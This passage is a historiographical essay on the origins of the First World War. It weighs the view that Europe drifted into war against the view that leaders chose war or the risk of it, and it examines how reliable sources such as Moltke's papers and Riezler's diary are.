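The fear depended on a belief that attackers had the advantage. Van Evera (1984) argues that Europeans increasingly believed this, and expected wars to be short and decisive, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence stronger. If the generals had expected defenders to win, a few lost days would have mattered far less. But this explanation fits Moltke badly. In 1905 he had predicted that a war against France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle", and his general staff's studies had concluded that Germany could not surround and destroy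 the French army. He pressed for speed in 1914 with little confidence that it would bring a quick victory.

### What the leaders understood

Trachtenberg criticizes the timetable argument but accepts part of it. He thinks Russia's general mobilization on 30 July stopped a negotiation that might otherwise have produced an agreement, a claim he calls "largely correct". But he doubts that military plans caught politicians unaware of the danger.

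Trachtenberg's best evidence is the Russians' secrecy. If ministers had thought the early measures carried no risk, they could have taken them openly. They understood, as other governments did, that Germany was counting on Russia to mobilize slowly and that the crisis could escalate very fast if Germany responded. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, wrote in 1923 that after the decisions of 24 July the war was "already a decided thing" and that the telegrams between the governments were mere staging. Trachtenberg suspects this goes too far, and Dobrorolsky was writing with knowledge of the outcome. Still, his account doesn't suggest that the railway schedules took him by surprise.

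Trachtenberg also questions the drift reading's assumption that diplomats were making progress until military measures interrupted them. They made little progress for most of July. German leaders thought the Russians were bluffing, so they kept trying to confine the war to Serbia. Bethmann Hollweg gave up that policy on 29 July, when he learned of Russia's partial mobilization, and did not demand that Vienna accept a negotiated solution until three in the morning on the 30th. Military measures therefore prompted the negotiation that they later cut short. They were also risky, because evidence of Russian resolve could persuade a German chancellor either to compromise or to fight while he still could. Trachtenberg thinks that Bethmann Hollweg was drawn to both that night.

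On this view, the politicians took a calculated risk by using the armies to put pressure on one another, and did not lose control to a timetable. But no single government controlled the combined effect. Robert Jervis, the political scientist who introduces the exchange, compares the last days before the war to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if both refused. Jervis reports that a student occasionally asks who put the players in that situation, which he calls a good question. For 1914, the question leads back to the men who drew up the war plans and those who approved them.

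### The Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August

The argument between the Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August is the best test of the view that military timetables drove Europe into war. The Kaiser believed that Britain had offered to stay neutral, so he wanted to send the whole army east. According to the account Moltke wrote that November, he replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that the Kaiser would end up with a crowd of armed men without supplies.

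At first sight this fits Taylor's title, because the supreme commander of the German army gave an order that the railway schedule made impossible to carry out.

But there was no schedule for the east because the general staff had stopped preparing one. Until 1913 it had kept a second plan ready for a deployment mainly against Russia. Moltke was already chief of staff when it dropped that plan, so he had helped create the obstacle he described to the Kaiser, and the civilians had let him. Gerhard Ritter, a German historian, thought that neither the politicians nor the generals in Berlin had sought war, but he still criticized Bethmann Hollweg for accepting without question the army's view of what was necessary.

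The Kaiser's intervention also had an effect. Over Moltke's protests, he stopped the troops who were about to enter Luxembourg. He dropped his demand and let them go on late that night because it had become clear that Britain had made no such offer. Nobody knows what the army could have done if he had insisted for another day.

The two men were arguing about which war to fight, and neither proposed calling off the war with Russia, which Germany declared that evening. The timetable therefore partly explains why a dispute in the Balkans led to an invasion of Belgium, and why France and Britain were in the war within days. It explains much less about why the German leaders were ready to fight Russia.

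### How rarely fear of an attack starts a war

If military pressure of this kind could easily push frightened governments into war, many wars should have begun that way. Political scientists call such wars pre-emptive, meaning that one side strikes first because it believes the other is about to attack. In a preventive war, one side attacks because of a more distant danger, such as a rival who will be stronger in three years.

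The political scientist Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars in a century, according to the Carnegie Council: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and the Six Day War of 1967. The Council's explanation is that governments hold back because they can seldom be certain whether a rival is preparing for attack or defence.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, reaches a much higher figure, estimating that 29 percent of 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were pre-emptive or preventive. The two results are compatible because Lindley counts both types together. He looked for wars in which a state that wanted to keep things as they were attacked one that wanted change. His databases do not record how imminent the threat was, so he could not separate the two types. He found that the attackers in these wars had less than half the total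 power of the states they attacked, which he takes as a sign of desperation. Fear seems to start wars fairly often, though hardly ever because a state expects an attack in the next few days.

Reiter's count weakens the claim that competing mobilizations tend to run out of control by themselves. Most crises in which armies prepare do not end in pre-emption, so an explanation of 1914 needs something besides the preparations. The count cannot show that mobilizations did not run out of control in 1914, since Reiter counts that war as pre-emptive. That classification is disputable, because the Germans did not expect the Russian army to cross the border that week; they feared that Russian preparations would spoil their own plan. Dale Copeland, who replies to Trachtenberg in the exchange Jervis introduces, thinks Germany was fighting a preventive war and that the order in which the armies mobilized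 distracts from what each government wanted.

### Where the drift reading succeeds and fails

Drift explains well why the war differed from what the leaders expected. Mombauer finds general agreement that nobody in power wanted a war of several years with casualties on that scale. Although that outcome may well have been inadvertent, it could still have followed from a decision to risk war, which is easy to overlook. For example, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare divides explanations into inadvertent and deliberate war, and lists as inadvertent the theory that Germany consciously risked a continental war and the gamble failed.

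Mutual fear also fits the account of a drift into war. The historian Thomas Otte, in his study of the crisis, concludes that a sense of weakness drove every great power except Britain and made it hard for them to pull back. Each government was well aware of its own weakness and saw the others mainly as threats. The leaders felt they had no choice. "My God, Mr Page, what else could we do?" King George V said to the American ambassador.

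Every government also lost time. On 29 July Grey told the Germans that, if they accepted mediation, he could obtain every possible satisfaction for Austria-Hungary. Two days later he went further, saying that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia rejected it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. This gave all sides a strong reason to compromise, but it came too late, because Berlin had learned of Russia's general mobilization. Albertini thought that the same words might have been decisive six or seven days earlier. Trachtenberg notes that the Russians moved too fast with their army while the British moved too slowly with their diplomacy, and nobody planned that combination. He also finds it astonishing how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement.

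The drift reading is much worse at explaining why some leaders stopped or changed direction. The Tsar withdrew his first order for general mobilization, which he could not have done if timetables had determined events. In Berlin the generals pleaded with the civilians, in what Mombauer calls "emotionally charged scenes", for permission to begin preparations. They had to wait until 31 July, when news of Russia's general mobilization was confirmed. The French cabinet kept its troops back from the frontier over Joffre's objections. 1914-1918-online explains that governments accepted such delays because they wanted to appear to their own people and to possible allies as the victims of an attack, and they gave up some of the military advantage of a sudden strike to do so. In all three capitals, politicians made soldiers wait for political reasons during the days when, on the drift reading, timetables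 determined what happened.

Drift also does not explain the leaders who refused a way out, because they were not trying to stop. Berchtold wanted the declaration of war on Serbia partly to prevent mediation. On 6 August, with the war already under way, Poincaré wrote in his diary that if Germany agreed to an American offer to mediate, it would be "the worst thing that could happen to us". He was confident of winning, and he feared that a settlement would leave Germany as powerful as before.

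Mombauer reported in 2015 that historians no longer think Europe drifted into an unavoidable war, and that recent books share an emphasis on what key individuals did. She is a party to this dispute. In her own book on the July Crisis, she judges Germany's part more harshly than Clark does, and a reviewer in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* called her and another historian "Fischer's granddaughters", after Fritz Fischer, who held Germany's leaders mainly responsible. Her finding is still credible, because the historians who share it disagree about nearly everything else. McMeekin, for example, has blamed Russia even more than Germany, but he too denies that long-term forces are enough to explain the war.

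They have given up the claim that the war was inevitable, but it could still have come about through drift. A series of steps can lead to a disaster no one intended, even if each step could have gone differently. The German historian Holger Afflerbach explains the war this way. Between 1871 and 1914 the great powers had settled one crisis after another without fighting each other, and their leaders grew confident that they could do so again. He attributes the war to "carelessness caused by overconfidence" and to a series of professional mistakes by a fairly small group of diplomats, politicians and military leaders.

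## What is the case that particular leaders chose war, or the risk of it?

Afflerbach blames a small group of men for making mistakes, but other historians think some of those men knew roughly what they were doing. Most of this argument concerns Germany. In its boldest version, Germany's leaders planned a European war and used the Sarajevo murders to start it. A more modest version doesn't require a long-standing plan, only that by July 1914 the leaders preferred a European war at once to a worse one later. In the most cautious version, they wanted a local war against Serbia and accepted the risk that it would spread. Any of these would make the war a decision, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

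### Fischer and the claim of a planned war

Fritz Fischer, a historian at Hamburg, began work in the German government's archives in the mid-1950s, shortly after the Allies returned the files they had seized in 1945. His first book, published in 1961, attributed "a considerable part" of the responsibility for the war to Germany. By his second, in 1969, he had concluded that Germany bore the main responsibility and that its leaders had sought the war. This argument is the Fischer thesis, and much of the 2017 exchange published by Jervis and colleagues is about how much of it still holds.

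The claim that German leaders planned the war depends heavily on one meeting. On 8 December 1912 the Kaiser called in his military and naval chiefs. Moltke told them that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz asked for a delay of eighteen months to widen the Kiel Canal for the navy's newest battleships. Fischer wrote that the men at the meeting decided on war and only postponed it. The suspicion is understandable, because the delay Tirpitz requested would have ended in June 1914.

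Hardly any historian still accepts that Germany planned the war long in advance. Bethmann Hollweg was not at the meeting, and over the next year and a half the government did little of what one would expect if it had set a date for war. Trachtenberg points out that Germany was spending only about 3.5 percent of its national income on its armed forces, had made few economic preparations for a long war, and had not settled how its army and Austria-Hungary's would divide the fighting. Moltke waited until the last days of the crisis to ask the Austrians to put their main strength against Russia, and they refused. In 1988 Fischer said he had never claimed that the war was planned long in advance, although in his second book he plainly says that it was.

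Fischer's account of the motive has also held up poorly. He argued that Germany's ruling classes hoped a war would relieve social tensions at home. But in June 1914 Bethmann Hollweg said that a world war would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and might destroy some thrones. Fischer also linked the July Crisis to Germany's ambition since the 1890s to become a world power. Trachtenberg objects that a man may smoke, drink and have a bad heart, but none of these explains his death if he dies in a plane crash. Germany did have such ambitions, but Fischer still had to show that they influenced its leaders' decisions in July.

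Trachtenberg also accuses Fischer of misusing several documents, but the historian Stephen Schuker rejects the charge in the same exchange. Many of Fischer's first critics had fought in the war, and in 1964 the West German government withdrew its funding for his planned lecture tour of the United States. By the 1980s, according to Mombauer, few historians accepted that Germany had premeditated the war, but most agreed that it bore a larger share of responsibility than the other powers. Germany could bear that larger share without having planned the war, and those who hold this view have mostly based it on Germany's fear of Russia.

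### Why a declining state might prefer to fight now

A preventive war, started to avoid fighting later from a weaker position, seems wasteful because it destroys things the two sides could have divided between them. If both see that the balance of power is shifting, they should be able to agree on terms that reflect it. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained why they may fail to agree even if neither misjudges anything.

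Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. One of them is declining and has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today. War is therefore worth 50 to the declining state (60 minus 10) and 30 to its rival (40 minus 10). If they instead agree that the declining state gets 60 and the rival 40, each is better off by 10.

In a few years, the declining state's chance of winning will be only 30 percent. The rival could then expect 70 minus 10, or 60, from a war, and would accept no settlement that gave it less. That leaves at most 40 for the declining state, which can get 50 by fighting today. The rival would gladly promise now to let the declining state keep 60. But once the rival is stronger, it will get 40 by keeping that promise and 60 by breaking it, and no court can enforce the promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The declining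 state attacks, and both states end up worse off than if the rival had made the promise and kept it.

In this example, the declining state fights because its chances of winning will fall by 30 points, which is more than the combined cost of the war, 20. It would also do better to fight at once if its chances were already poor, for instance if it expected them to fall from 40 percent to 10. Moltke's doubts about a quick victory are therefore no evidence against a preventive motive.

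The result, however, depends heavily on how much damage war would do. If it did 20 of damage to each side, fighting today would be worth 40 to the declining state, and by waiting it could get as much as 50. This makes it hard to explain 1914 as a rational preventive war, because the German leaders expected enormous damage. Bethmann Hollweg had told the German parliament in 1913 that a world war would make all earlier wars look like a childish game. On 28 July 1914 Moltke wrote that the coming war would destroy the civilization of almost all Europe for decades. Men who believed this should have been willing to give up a great deal for a few more years of peace.

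That would not hold if they thought they would have to fight anyway. They would then suffer the damage of war whatever they did, and the comparison in the original example would be between 50 now and 20 later. Schuker says that Bethmann Hollweg, Moltke and the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, all took for granted that Russia would attack once it was strong enough. The case for a preventive war depended more on that belief than on the number of Russian divisions.

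There is good evidence that the German leaders thought in these terms. Moltke told Jagow before the crisis that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them. Russia was expanding its army and its western railways, and expected to finish around 1917. In 1918 Bethmann Hollweg conceded that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and recalled the army's claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. He said this after nearly four years of war. Some historians, including Thomas Otte, deny that he was thinking of a preventive war in 1914, but his later account fits what Moltke was saying before the crisis.

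Historians disagree about whether the fear was reasonable. Jervis thinks it was not unreasonable. Schuker calls it a paranoid fantasy, since the Germans had no intelligence that a stronger Russia would be hostile. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, made a similar argument at the time, writing to Jagow that Russia had no motive to attack Germany and that the general staff had talked of striking Russia first ever since Bismarck's day. Germany could also have slowed the decline by spending more on its army. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that it could have afforded to spend far more, and that its political institutions, not its economy, prevented it from doing so.

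### Copeland's preference rankings

Fear of decline might lead a government to start a war, or only to take more risks. Copeland argues that Germany's leaders wanted the war. He says that to settle the matter, historians need to know how each government ranked all the outcomes it could foresee, and that collecting warlike remarks from every capital is not enough. In his reply to Trachtenberg, he lists five outcomes, leaving Britain out for simplicity: the existing peace, a settlement negotiated during the crisis, a local war in the Balkans, a continental war fought with allies, and a continental war fought without them.

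| Rank | Germany, according to Copeland | Germany, as Copeland reads Trachtenberg | France, according to Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continental war with allies | Local war | Existing peace |
| 2 | Local war | Negotiated settlement | Negotiated settlement |
| 3 | Negotiated settlement | Existing peace | Continental war with allies |
| 4 | Existing peace | Continental war with allies | Continental war without allies |
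| 5 | Continental war without allies | Continental war without allies | |

On Trachtenberg's view, Germany was playing a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. The crash here is war. On Copeland's view, Germany preferred war, provided that Austria-Hungary fought alongside it. This would explain why German leaders cared so much about Russia mobilizing first. If Russia seemed to be the aggressor, Austria-Hungary would fight and German workers would support the war.

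Copeland says any explanation of the war has to account for why Germany held Austria-Hungary back in the winter of 1912–13 but urged it on in 1914. In February 1913 Bethmann Hollweg warned Berchtold that Russia could hardly stand by while Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, and that it would be a grave error to use force just when a settlement on better terms was in prospect. On the same day, Moltke wrote to Conrad that a European war had to come sooner or later, "but the aggression must come from the Slavs". Copeland infers that Bethmann Hollweg and Moltke were waiting for the army's expansion and the widening of the Kiel Canal, and that by July 1914 they were ready.

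The letters show that the chancellor knew how Russia might react. But Trachtenberg points out that in 1913 he wanted to restrain Austria-Hungary, and so had reason to stress the danger. The heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne was also still alive in 1913, and a government that had always meant to support its ally in a serious quarrel might well have behaved differently after his murder in Sarajevo.

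The other puzzle is why Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it expected to fight a major battle in the east. The declaration had no military purpose, and it infuriated the generals, who had not known it was coming. Copeland thinks that Bethmann Hollweg wanted to prevent Austria-Hungary and Russia from settling their dispute at the last moment. He cites an official in the German foreign office who reportedly said that the government's only fear was that Russia would give way. That remark reached print third-hand, through a neutral diplomat and then the memoirs of the British ambassador in Russia.

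Copeland has a better witness for Moltke's views, an admiral who was present when the Kaiser ordered a halt in the west later that day. The admiral recorded Moltke's protest, which ended, "All we need now is for Russia to back off as well." Moltke plainly did not want the war called off, though he was watching years of work fall apart and may have been sarcastic. But the Kaiser was overjoyed at the thought of not having to fight France, which is evidence against extending Moltke's view to the whole government. Copeland has good evidence of what Moltke wanted as chief of staff, but much less that the Kaiser, who had to sign the orders, wanted the same.

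### The gamble on a local war

A weaker claim is that Germany's leaders took a calculated risk. Gerd Krumeich, a German historian whose study of the crisis Mombauer discusses at length, argues that Germany and Austria-Hungary risked everything on a single gamble. They would let Austria-Hungary attack Serbia and see what Russia did. If Russia stayed out, Austria-Hungary would be rid of the Serbian threat and the balance of power would shift in the two allies' favour. If Russia fought, they would conclude that it had always meant to, and that war was better now than in 1917. Krumeich calls this a "test" of Russia's readiness for war. He thinks the two governments acted out of fear of the future, not ambition for world power, but he still holds them mainly responsible because they "lit the powder keg".

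The best evidence comes from the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann Hollweg's private secretary. On 8 July, three days after the Kaiser's promise to Austria-Hungary, Riezler recorded the chancellor's reasoning. If war came from the east, so that Germany fought for Austria-Hungary and not the other way round, Germany had a prospect of winning it. If war did not come, because the Tsar did not want it or France advised peace, Germany still had a prospect of splitting Russia and France over the affair. Copeland takes the word "still" to mean that splitting the alliance was only second best. One adverb is weak evidence for that, and the passage reads just as naturally if Bethmann believed he would gain either way. In August Riezler wrote to his fiancée that the war was not exactly intended but had been "taken into account", and had come at the most favourable moment.

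This reasoning depended heavily on what Russia was expected to do, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the existing peace is worth 40 to Germany, a local war that splits the opposing alliance 70, and a general war 20. Backing Austria-Hungary is then a good bet as long as the chance of a general war is below 60 percent. On 5 July the Kaiser, the chancellor and the army's leaders apparently agreed that Russia would stay out if the Austrians moved quickly, so the bet looked sound to them. But Arthur Zimmermann, the second man in the foreign office, is said to have put the chance of a general war at 90 percent. Anyone who believed that and still went ahead must have thought a general war nearly as good as peace, worth at least about 37 in this example.

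At that point the gamble and the preference for war are hard to tell apart, which is partly why historians have argued over them for so long. Jagow's letter to Lichnowsky of 18 July fits both. In it he said he hoped to keep the war local and did not want a preventive war, but added that if the opportunity offered itself, "we must not recoil". Trachtenberg believes Jagow did hope to keep the war local, while Schuker reads the letter as an argument for war.

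Still, calculated risk is the best-supported version. It explains the talk in early July of keeping the Russians out, which is hard to reconcile with a planned war. It also meets the tests for a decision. Bethmann Hollweg could have advised caution, as he had in 1913, and he knew what might follow. He told Riezler on 6 July that an action against Serbia could lead to a world war, and a week later he called the policy a leap into the dark. According to Schuker, he carried on rather than step aside because he thought any successor would handle the pressures on him worse, a claim about replaceability that politicians usually find easy to believe.

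### Choices in Paris, St Petersburg and Vienna

Several historians have found leaders outside Germany who also took risks, or even wanted the war. Sean McMeekin makes the boldest claim, writing in a 2011 book that the war was "Russia's war even more than it was Germany's". On his account, the Russian government used the crisis to pursue its old aim of controlling Constantinople and the Straits, the Ottoman-held passage between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. The motive is credible because, according to Schuker, nearly three-quarters of Russia's foreign trade went through the Straits, and the Ottomans had closed them during recent wars. The Ottomans were also about to receive modern battleships from Britain, so Russia had some reason to hurry.

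But Mombauer reports that McMeekin has failed to convince most of his colleagues. Otte finds no evidence of aggressive Russian designs. It is also hard to explain why Russia would have chosen war in 1914, when its war and navy ministers privately expected their forces to be inferior until 1917 or 1918. McMeekin's further claim that the Germans went to war "kicking and screaming" has little support, given Germany's blank check to Austria-Hungary. Mombauer compares him with Fischer, who studied one government closely and then found that it was to blame. A historian who spends years in one country's archive will know who was scheming there and may overlook the part that other governments' schemers played.

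Stefan Schmidt's 2009 study of French policy argues, more carefully, that Raymond Poincaré also took a calculated risk. Poincaré wanted to hold the alliance with Russia together and win a diplomatic victory, and he was ready to risk war if Germany pressed on. Schmidt does not argue that he wanted the crisis to end in war. Poincaré's conduct during the crisis supports this account. When he heard that the Russians meant to advise Serbia not to resist an invasion, he called it an abdication and a black day for the alliance. He also suspected them of looking for a way out of their obligations.

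Samuel Williamson gives Vienna a more central role. He argued earlier that Berchtold decided on war before the German promise arrived, and in the title of one essay he called Berchtold "the man who could have prevented the Great War". In *July 1914 revisited and revised* (2014), he recalls that on 2 August 1914 the Harvard historian Albert Bushnell Hart named Austria-Hungary's fear of a Serbian empire as the real cause of the war. Germany invaded Belgium two days later, and within weeks most people in the Allied countries held Germany fully responsible, a belief he says is now eroding. In his view, Germany remains central to any explanation, but recent research shows a more desperate Austria-Hungary, a more culpable Serbia and a more aggressive alliance between France and Russia.

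There is much to support this view. Only Austria-Hungary wanted to fight Serbia, and no other government could have made it do so. Even Poincaré, when he read the German documents in the 1920s, was surprised to find chaos in Berlin rather than a plan, and concluded that the "real criminals" had been in Vienna. He added that they could not have acted without German support. The choice in Vienna and the promise in Berlin were both necessary, so it makes little sense to ask which of them caused the war.

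### Was preventive thinking peculiar to Germany?

Trachtenberg accepts that Germany's leaders thought in terms of preventive war but denies that this makes them primarily responsible, because he finds the same thinking among their opponents. In November 1912 the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, reportedly said that war was unavoidable and that Russia would profit if it started early. General Édouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, favoured a war in early 1913, when France and Russia were ready and Austria-Hungary was in confusion. On 30 July 1914 he wrote that France would never find a better occasion. That day the Russian military attaché in Paris noticed "unconcealed joy" at the French general staff, and a day later a Bavarian officer saw beaming faces in the Berlin war ministry.

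Copeland answers that Trachtenberg has confused two ideas. One is that war is coming whatever we do, so we had better fight it under good conditions. The other is that peace would continue if we let it, but peace is making us weaker, so we must start a war. Copeland counts only the second as a preventive motive. By late July the French and Russians could see that Germany was likely to fight, and it made sense for them to want to fight together rather than one at a time. Before that, they had every reason to wait, because Russia was growing stronger each year. If Germany had restrained Austria-Hungary again, France would have been content.

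This distinction is useful, but it also weakens the case against Germany. Many German leaders believed that war with Russia was bound to come, and by Copeland's definition, leaders who believe this are not waging a preventive war. Copeland would reply that the Germans misjudged Russia while the French were right about Germany. That may be so, but a ranking of outcomes cannot show who judged the other side correctly.

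Schuker disputes the evidence. He says Castelnau had no influence on policy, because French governments had distrusted the army ever since the Dreyfus affair, in which officers had framed a Jewish captain for treason. The left and centre-left had won the elections of spring 1914, and René Viviani, the premier, said crudely that France did not care about Serbia at all. In Germany, by contrast, the generals had prestige, and the Kaiser listened to them. Sukhomlinov is a poor witness too, because he talked tough in official meetings while privately trying to let Sazonov know how weak the army was.

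Schuker is right that joy among staff officers proves little, and Copeland is right that much of the evidence comes from the last days of July. But neither point rules out that Poincaré chose war or the risk of it. If the Russian ambassador reported him accurately, Poincaré told him in October 1912 that he was "not afraid" of having to start a war under certain circumstances. France also had its own closing window of opportunity. It could count on Russia to fight in a quarrel over the Balkans, but perhaps not in some other quarrel with Germany. A French leader might therefore have preferred a war over Serbia to one over, say, Morocco, even if he wanted neither.

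On balance, the exchange suggests that Germany had the strongest motive for preventive war and that the people who held it there were the most influential, though other governments were also willing to fight. Jervis declines to judge the debate, but he observes that one state may bear the main responsibility for what happened in July while others bear a good deal of responsibility for how Europe came to be in that position.

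### Why Russia did not buy time

If Russia was rising and Germany was tempted to attack before it was too late, Russia's obvious course was to give way over Serbia and wait three years. Jack Levy and William Mulligan examined why it did not in *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (2017). Theorists of preventive war usually focus on the declining state's reasoning and write much less about a rising state that expects an attack.

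The Russian ministers who met on 24 July 1914 considered giving way. Sazonov told them that Russia had already backed down twice in five years, over Bosnia and then Albania, and that if it did so again, the other powers would see it as a state in decay and challenge it further. Alexander Krivoshein, the influential agriculture minister, said that nobody in Russia wanted war but that concessions were no guarantee of peace. Sazonov also reasoned that Vienna and Berlin would not have written such an ultimatum unless they were already seeking a European war, in which case concessions would not gain Russia any time.

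Fearon's problem also applied to Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russia would have gained from abandoning Serbia only if they stopped there, and they could not commit to stopping, just as Russia could not commit to restraint in 1917. A concession might also have deprived Russia of what was making it stronger, because it depended on French loans to build its railways and Poincaré was already worried about its loyalty.

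Ministers also had more personal reasons. The war and navy ministers knew that their forces were not ready, but feared being called cowards if they said so openly. The interior minister warned privately that the masses cared more about revolution than about victory over Germany. If the cabinet had heard all this plainly, it might still have stood by Serbia, but it would have found it harder to convince itself that firmness was the safer course.

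### What the emphasis on choice explains badly

The hesitation in Berlin is hard to reconcile with the view that Germany's leaders wanted a European war. By 28 July such a war was close, but the Kaiser then proposed that the Austrians stop in Belgrade, and the chancellor pressed Vienna to negotiate. On 30 July the Kaiser wrote in the margin of a dispatch that a net had suddenly been thrown over Germany's head. That night Moltke, who had been urging war for years, reportedly wept as he predicted that Britain would join in.

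Copeland and Schuker reply that the delays were meant to put the blame on Russia. Some of them surely were. Bethmann Hollweg's telegrams to Vienna are just what a chancellor who wanted to look innocent would have sent, and Schuker dismisses his statement on 30 July that control had been lost as a remark intended for the Social Democrats. But only the Kaiser's own officials would have seen his note in the margin. The hesitation looks much more like that of leaders who had gambled on Russia giving way and saw that it would not. Even so, calculated risk does not explain why they then went ahead, when the Kaiser had already described terms he could accept.

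Fear is a weak clue to who chose the war, because nearly everyone was afraid. German leaders feared Russia, the Austrians feared Serbia, the French feared being left alone with Germany, and the Russians feared that one more retreat would end their status as a great power. Copeland tries to solve this problem by ranking what each government wanted, but he infers the rankings largely from what the governments did. If we conclude from Germany's declaration of war on 1 August that it wanted war, we cannot use that desire as independent evidence for why it declared war.

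It is hardest to explain why so many governments misjudged one another in the same few weeks. Otte finds recklessness in every capital except London and writes of a "near-collective failure of statecraft". If a few men in one capital, whether Berlin, Vienna or St Petersburg, caused the war, it seems a remarkable coincidence that their opponents also chose to run such risks that month.

Earlier crises partly explain the choices leaders made in July 1914. Russia had given way in 1909 and again at the end of 1912, so a German or Austrian minister could expect it to do so again. Sazonov concluded from the same events that Russia could not give way again. Both conclusions were sensible, but they left each side surprised by the other's next move. An account of one government's choices can include all this only by describing what the other governments were doing, and it then accepts much of the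 case for drift.

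## How good is the evidence about who decided what in 1914?

Bethmann Hollweg's private papers no longer exist, and neither do Moltke's diaries. The dispute over Germany's part in the war depends largely on what these two men wanted, so historians have to work it out from official files, other people's diaries and memoirs written after the defeat. An enormous amount of such material exists for Germany and the other powers, but much of it was first published by editors who had an interest in who got the blame.

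### Governments as editors

Governments began publishing evidence almost as soon as the war started. These "coloured books", named after their bindings, were selections of diplomatic documents edited by diplomats. The title of the German one began *How Russia and her Ruler betrayed Germany's confidence*, and the French one was called *How Germany forced the War* (Keiger 2024).

Some editors also altered documents. On 31 July 1914 Maurice Paléologue, the French ambassador in St Petersburg, sent Paris a short telegram announcing Russia's general mobilization. The version in the French book has an extra paragraph that justifies the step as a response to German and Austrian mobilization measures that had not been taken at that point. The essay *Revisionists, anti-revisionists, and the world war of documents* reports that someone at the French foreign ministry may have added the paragraph that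 same day, before the premier saw the telegram. If so, it was more than wartime propaganda, because it would have misled the premier about who had mobilized first while he was still deciding what France should do.

After the war, revolutionary governments in Russia, Bavaria and Berlin published documents to discredit the regimes they had replaced. In Berlin, Karl Kautsky, a socialist who had opposed the war, edited the documents until the government appointed two editors with more patriotic views to tone down his work. The published volumes still include many of the Kaiser's marginal notes. *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (Mulligan, 2016) reports that the forty-volume series the German Foreign Office produced in the 1920s omits some of the most revealing notes and contains falsified documents.

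The other powers were not much more candid. Harold Temperley, who helped to edit the British series, wrote, "We cannot, of course, tell the whole truth." Only 19 of the 54 members of the French commission were historians. Most of the others were diplomats, including Paléologue. Yugoslavia refused to publish Serbia's documents, so for a long time historians had to rely on a collection by a former Serbian diplomat who was hostile to the government he had served.

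Even so, the rival editions are much more useful together than any one alone. When two ambassadors met, both usually reported the conversation, and an editor in Berlin could not alter the copy in London. The worst remaining distortion was in coverage. Mulligan points out that historians between the wars could seldom see the files of other ministries, and so assumed that foreign ministries had made the important decisions. Generals and businessmen hardly appeared. Coverage also varied between countries. The Austrian edition has 11,000 documents on six years of Balkan policy, while the German one has 15,000 on forty-four years of policy everywhere.

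Governments could also keep a finding from the public after releasing the documents behind it. In 1927 the jurist Hermann Kantorowicz completed a study for a German parliamentary inquiry and found that Germany and Austria-Hungary had led Europe into the war. History Answers' *How Germany Used the “Unfair” Treaty of Versailles to Dodge World War* recounts that the Foreign Office shelved the study, which did not appear until 1967.

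### What became of Moltke's papers

Individuals had reputations to protect, and Moltke's papers show how much families and colleagues could alter the record. After he died in 1916, the army sent his former adjutant to pick out the important documents. His widow published a selection of letters and memoirs in 1922. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, calls the selection thoroughly unreliable because the widow edited it heavily and probably left out whatever might have incriminated him. When the Russians reached Berlin in 1945, Moltke's eldest son burned most of the remaining papers.

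The widow's volume includes the account Moltke wrote in November 1914, which historians rely on for his side of the argument with the Kaiser on 1 August. She had tried to publish it in 1919, hoping to show the Allies that Germany had been too chaotic to plan a war. The Foreign Office and the army stopped her because they feared it would reveal an earlier German plan to march through the Netherlands, where the Kaiser was living in exile and depended on the Dutch not to hand him over. Moltke wrote the account to defend his conduct after he was dismissed, and his widow wanted to protect his reputation. He probably did resist the change of plan, since an admiral who was present recorded his protest, but the exact words he reports are less reliable.

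Other officers, who admired Moltke's predecessor, Schlieffen, blamed Moltke for losing the war. They portrayed him as a weak man who had ruined a brilliant plan. Mombauer thinks this also made him look less responsible for starting the war, since a weak and insignificant man could hardly have pushed Germany into it.

Mombauer could challenge the earlier portrait of Moltke because more evidence had turned up. The Red Army had taken away part of the German army's archive in Potsdam, which historians believed bombing had destroyed in 1945. In 1988 the Soviet Union returned about forty tons of files, including copies of lost documents and recollections that the army's historians had gathered from officers after 1919. Mombauer concluded from these files that Moltke had pressed for war more consistently than earlier historians thought. But the army's historians were mostly officers themselves,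 so this evidence too came through people with a stake in what it showed.

### The Riezler diary

Afflerbach (2008) writes in *Ein Fukuyama seiner Zeit?* that because Bethmann Hollweg's papers are gone, the diary of his secretary, Kurt Riezler, is the only source for the chancellor's thinking. The diary is also the main evidence for the view that Germany took a calculated risk. In the entry for 7 July 1914, the chancellor gives Riezler a "shattering" picture of Germany's position. The next day's entry describes how Germany might gain whether or not war came.

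Riezler had not wanted anyone to publish his diary. APuZ's *Weltherrschaft durch Hegemonie* (1972) relates that his brother destroyed the pre-war volumes after Riezler died in 1955, and that the historian Karl Dietrich Erdmann then persuaded Riezler's daughter to release the rest, against the original terms of the will. Erdmann was a declared opponent of Fischer, and he announced that the diary proved Fischer wrong while he was still the only historian who had seen it. His edition came out in 1972, but the family kept the manuscripts closed for years afterwards, though Erdmann tried to have them opened. Fischer's supporters naturally suspected Erdmann of doctoring the text.

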